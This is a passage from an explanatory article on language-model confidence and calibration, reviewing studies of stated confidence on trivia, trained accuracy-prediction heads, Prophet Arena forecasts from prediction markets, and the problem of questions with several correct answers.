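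### Stated confidence and agreement in tests

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these signals for two families of models on 100 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. After they corrected for errors in the benchmark, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Agreement with three further samples had lower AUROCs, of 0.765 and 0.790.

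Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties. More samples would reduce the ties but would not help with mistakes that a model repeats every time. All the samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

The exact AUROCs are uncertain because there are so few errors. They also don't measure calibration. A model that assigned 99% confidence to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC despite being badly overconfident about its mistakes.

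A language model's stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask again about the same fixed answers, it changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For someone who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, this would have changed the decision in 4% to 9% of cases.

Results on easy trivia may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging which text a 17-year-old had written. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness over 324 answers, which is statistically significant but very weak. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so these models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated a confidence of about 88% on almost every question.

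Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across models, and confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. Temperature scaling cannot fix a negative correlation between confidence and correctness, because rescaling a single stated number keeps the answers in the same order. These results come from one narrow task and do not show how well the same models' confidence matches their accuracy in areas such as programming or medicine.

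### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues asked what a model learns when it trains on its own record. They used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

For each question, the researchers calculated two numbers from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. *Accuracy* was the probability of the correct option. *Consistency* measured how concentrated the probabilities were:

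consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. With four options, a model that gives 0.97 to the correct one and 0.01 to each of the others has an accuracy of 0.97 and a consistency of 0.88. If the 0.97 is on a wrong option instead, the accuracy falls to 0.01 and the consistency stays at 0.88.

Before training, the researchers asked the models to state how likely they were to answer correctly. The stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. The prediction came from a small output head, trained with the model, that returned a number between 0 and 1. On topics left out of training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the gain may come from using an output head instead of generated text, rather than from the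 training itself.

The trained confidence followed different signals on different questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, these were the correlations on the held-out topics:

| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the predicted accuracy never fell below the 25% expected from guessing, but the true accuracy was close to zero on many questions because the model consistently chose the same wrong option. The trained confidence was high on many of these questions.

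Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems were similar to the ones in training, whereas a held-out medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. They checked this by testing every model on every data set. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, too, confidence was closer to consistency when the question was less similar to the training questions.

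Their explanation is that a model can learn how accurate it is on familiar topics from its past results, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar topics it can rely only on its confidence in each answer, which may be as high for a false answer as for a true one. The training loss rewarded accurate probabilities only on the training questions, so a proper score doesn't guarantee that the model will be well calibrated on other questions.

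Consistency is still useful when a model is usually right, because its confident answers are then mostly correct. But anyone with access to the option probabilities can compute consistency without extra training. So the trained confidence seems to add little information outside familiar topics, at least for multiple-choice questions.

A correlation of 0.73 does not show calibration either, because a model whose confidence was 20 points too high on every question could have the same correlation. Larger models that reason before answering might also find errors that these models could not.

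### Forecasts of real events

A model can't have memorized the answers to questions about the future. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which takes such questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The data cover 1,367 events that ended by October 11, 2025, and 72,136 yes-or-no questions about them. One event might be the NBA championship, with a separate question for each team.

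All models received the current market prices and the same news reports, collected by a search system based on GPT-4o. Each model then gave a probability for every question. Yang and colleagues report that many models had small calibration errors. The models were slower than the markets to take in new information as an event approached its end.

A small calibration error is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because a forecast of 1/30 for each of the 30 NBA teams would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.03. There are also about 53 questions per event, and questions about the same event depend on one another, so the data contain much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

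A model that copied the market prices would be as well calibrated as the market without contributing any judgement of its own. Yang and colleagues use such a forecaster as a baseline. A model with a better Brier score than this baseline must have added information, which its calibration error alone cannot show.

Forecasts can also contradict one another. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work on this problem, with the example of a model that gives each major American party a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A check that pooled these forecasts with many others might not reveal the contradiction, but adding the two probabilities would, because they total 120%.

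### Questions with several right answers

Most of these tests avoid the ambiguity that ordinary questions often have. Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with one correct option, and Prophet Arena requires questions with a clear yes-or-no outcome.

"Who won the World Cup in 2023?" has at least three right answers, because Spain won the women's football tournament, Australia the men's cricket and South Africa the men's rugby. A model that had learned all three results might answer "Spain" in 40% of samples, "Australia" in 35% and "South Africa" in 25%. The low agreement between samples would suggest that the model hadn't learned the answer, although each answer is correct for some reading of the question. The statements about digits of π posed the same problem. Training on pairs of answers partly solved it there, but requires two independent answers to each question.

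It is also unclear how confident the model should say it is in the answer "Spain". If the answer counts as correct under any reading of the question, the confidence should be close to 1. If the answer has to fit what the person meant, and 40% of the people who ask the question mean football, the confidence should be 0.4. If the model is also only 90% sure that Spain won the football, these become 0.9 and 0.36, assuming that "Spain" is wrong for every other sport.

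A single confidence number doesn't show whether the uncertainty is about what the question means or about the answer. A model could instead give a probability for each meaning and a confidence in the answer under that meaning, or reply with a clarifying question. To check the probabilities of the meanings, researchers would have to ask many people who posed the question what they meant, much as they collect many labels for an ambiguous photograph.

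A benchmark with one accepted answer per question can't make this distinction. If "Australia" is correct but the answer key lists only "Spain", a model that answers "Australia" with 95% confidence counts as wrong and overconfident. Training on that key would teach the model to lower its confidence in a correct answer.
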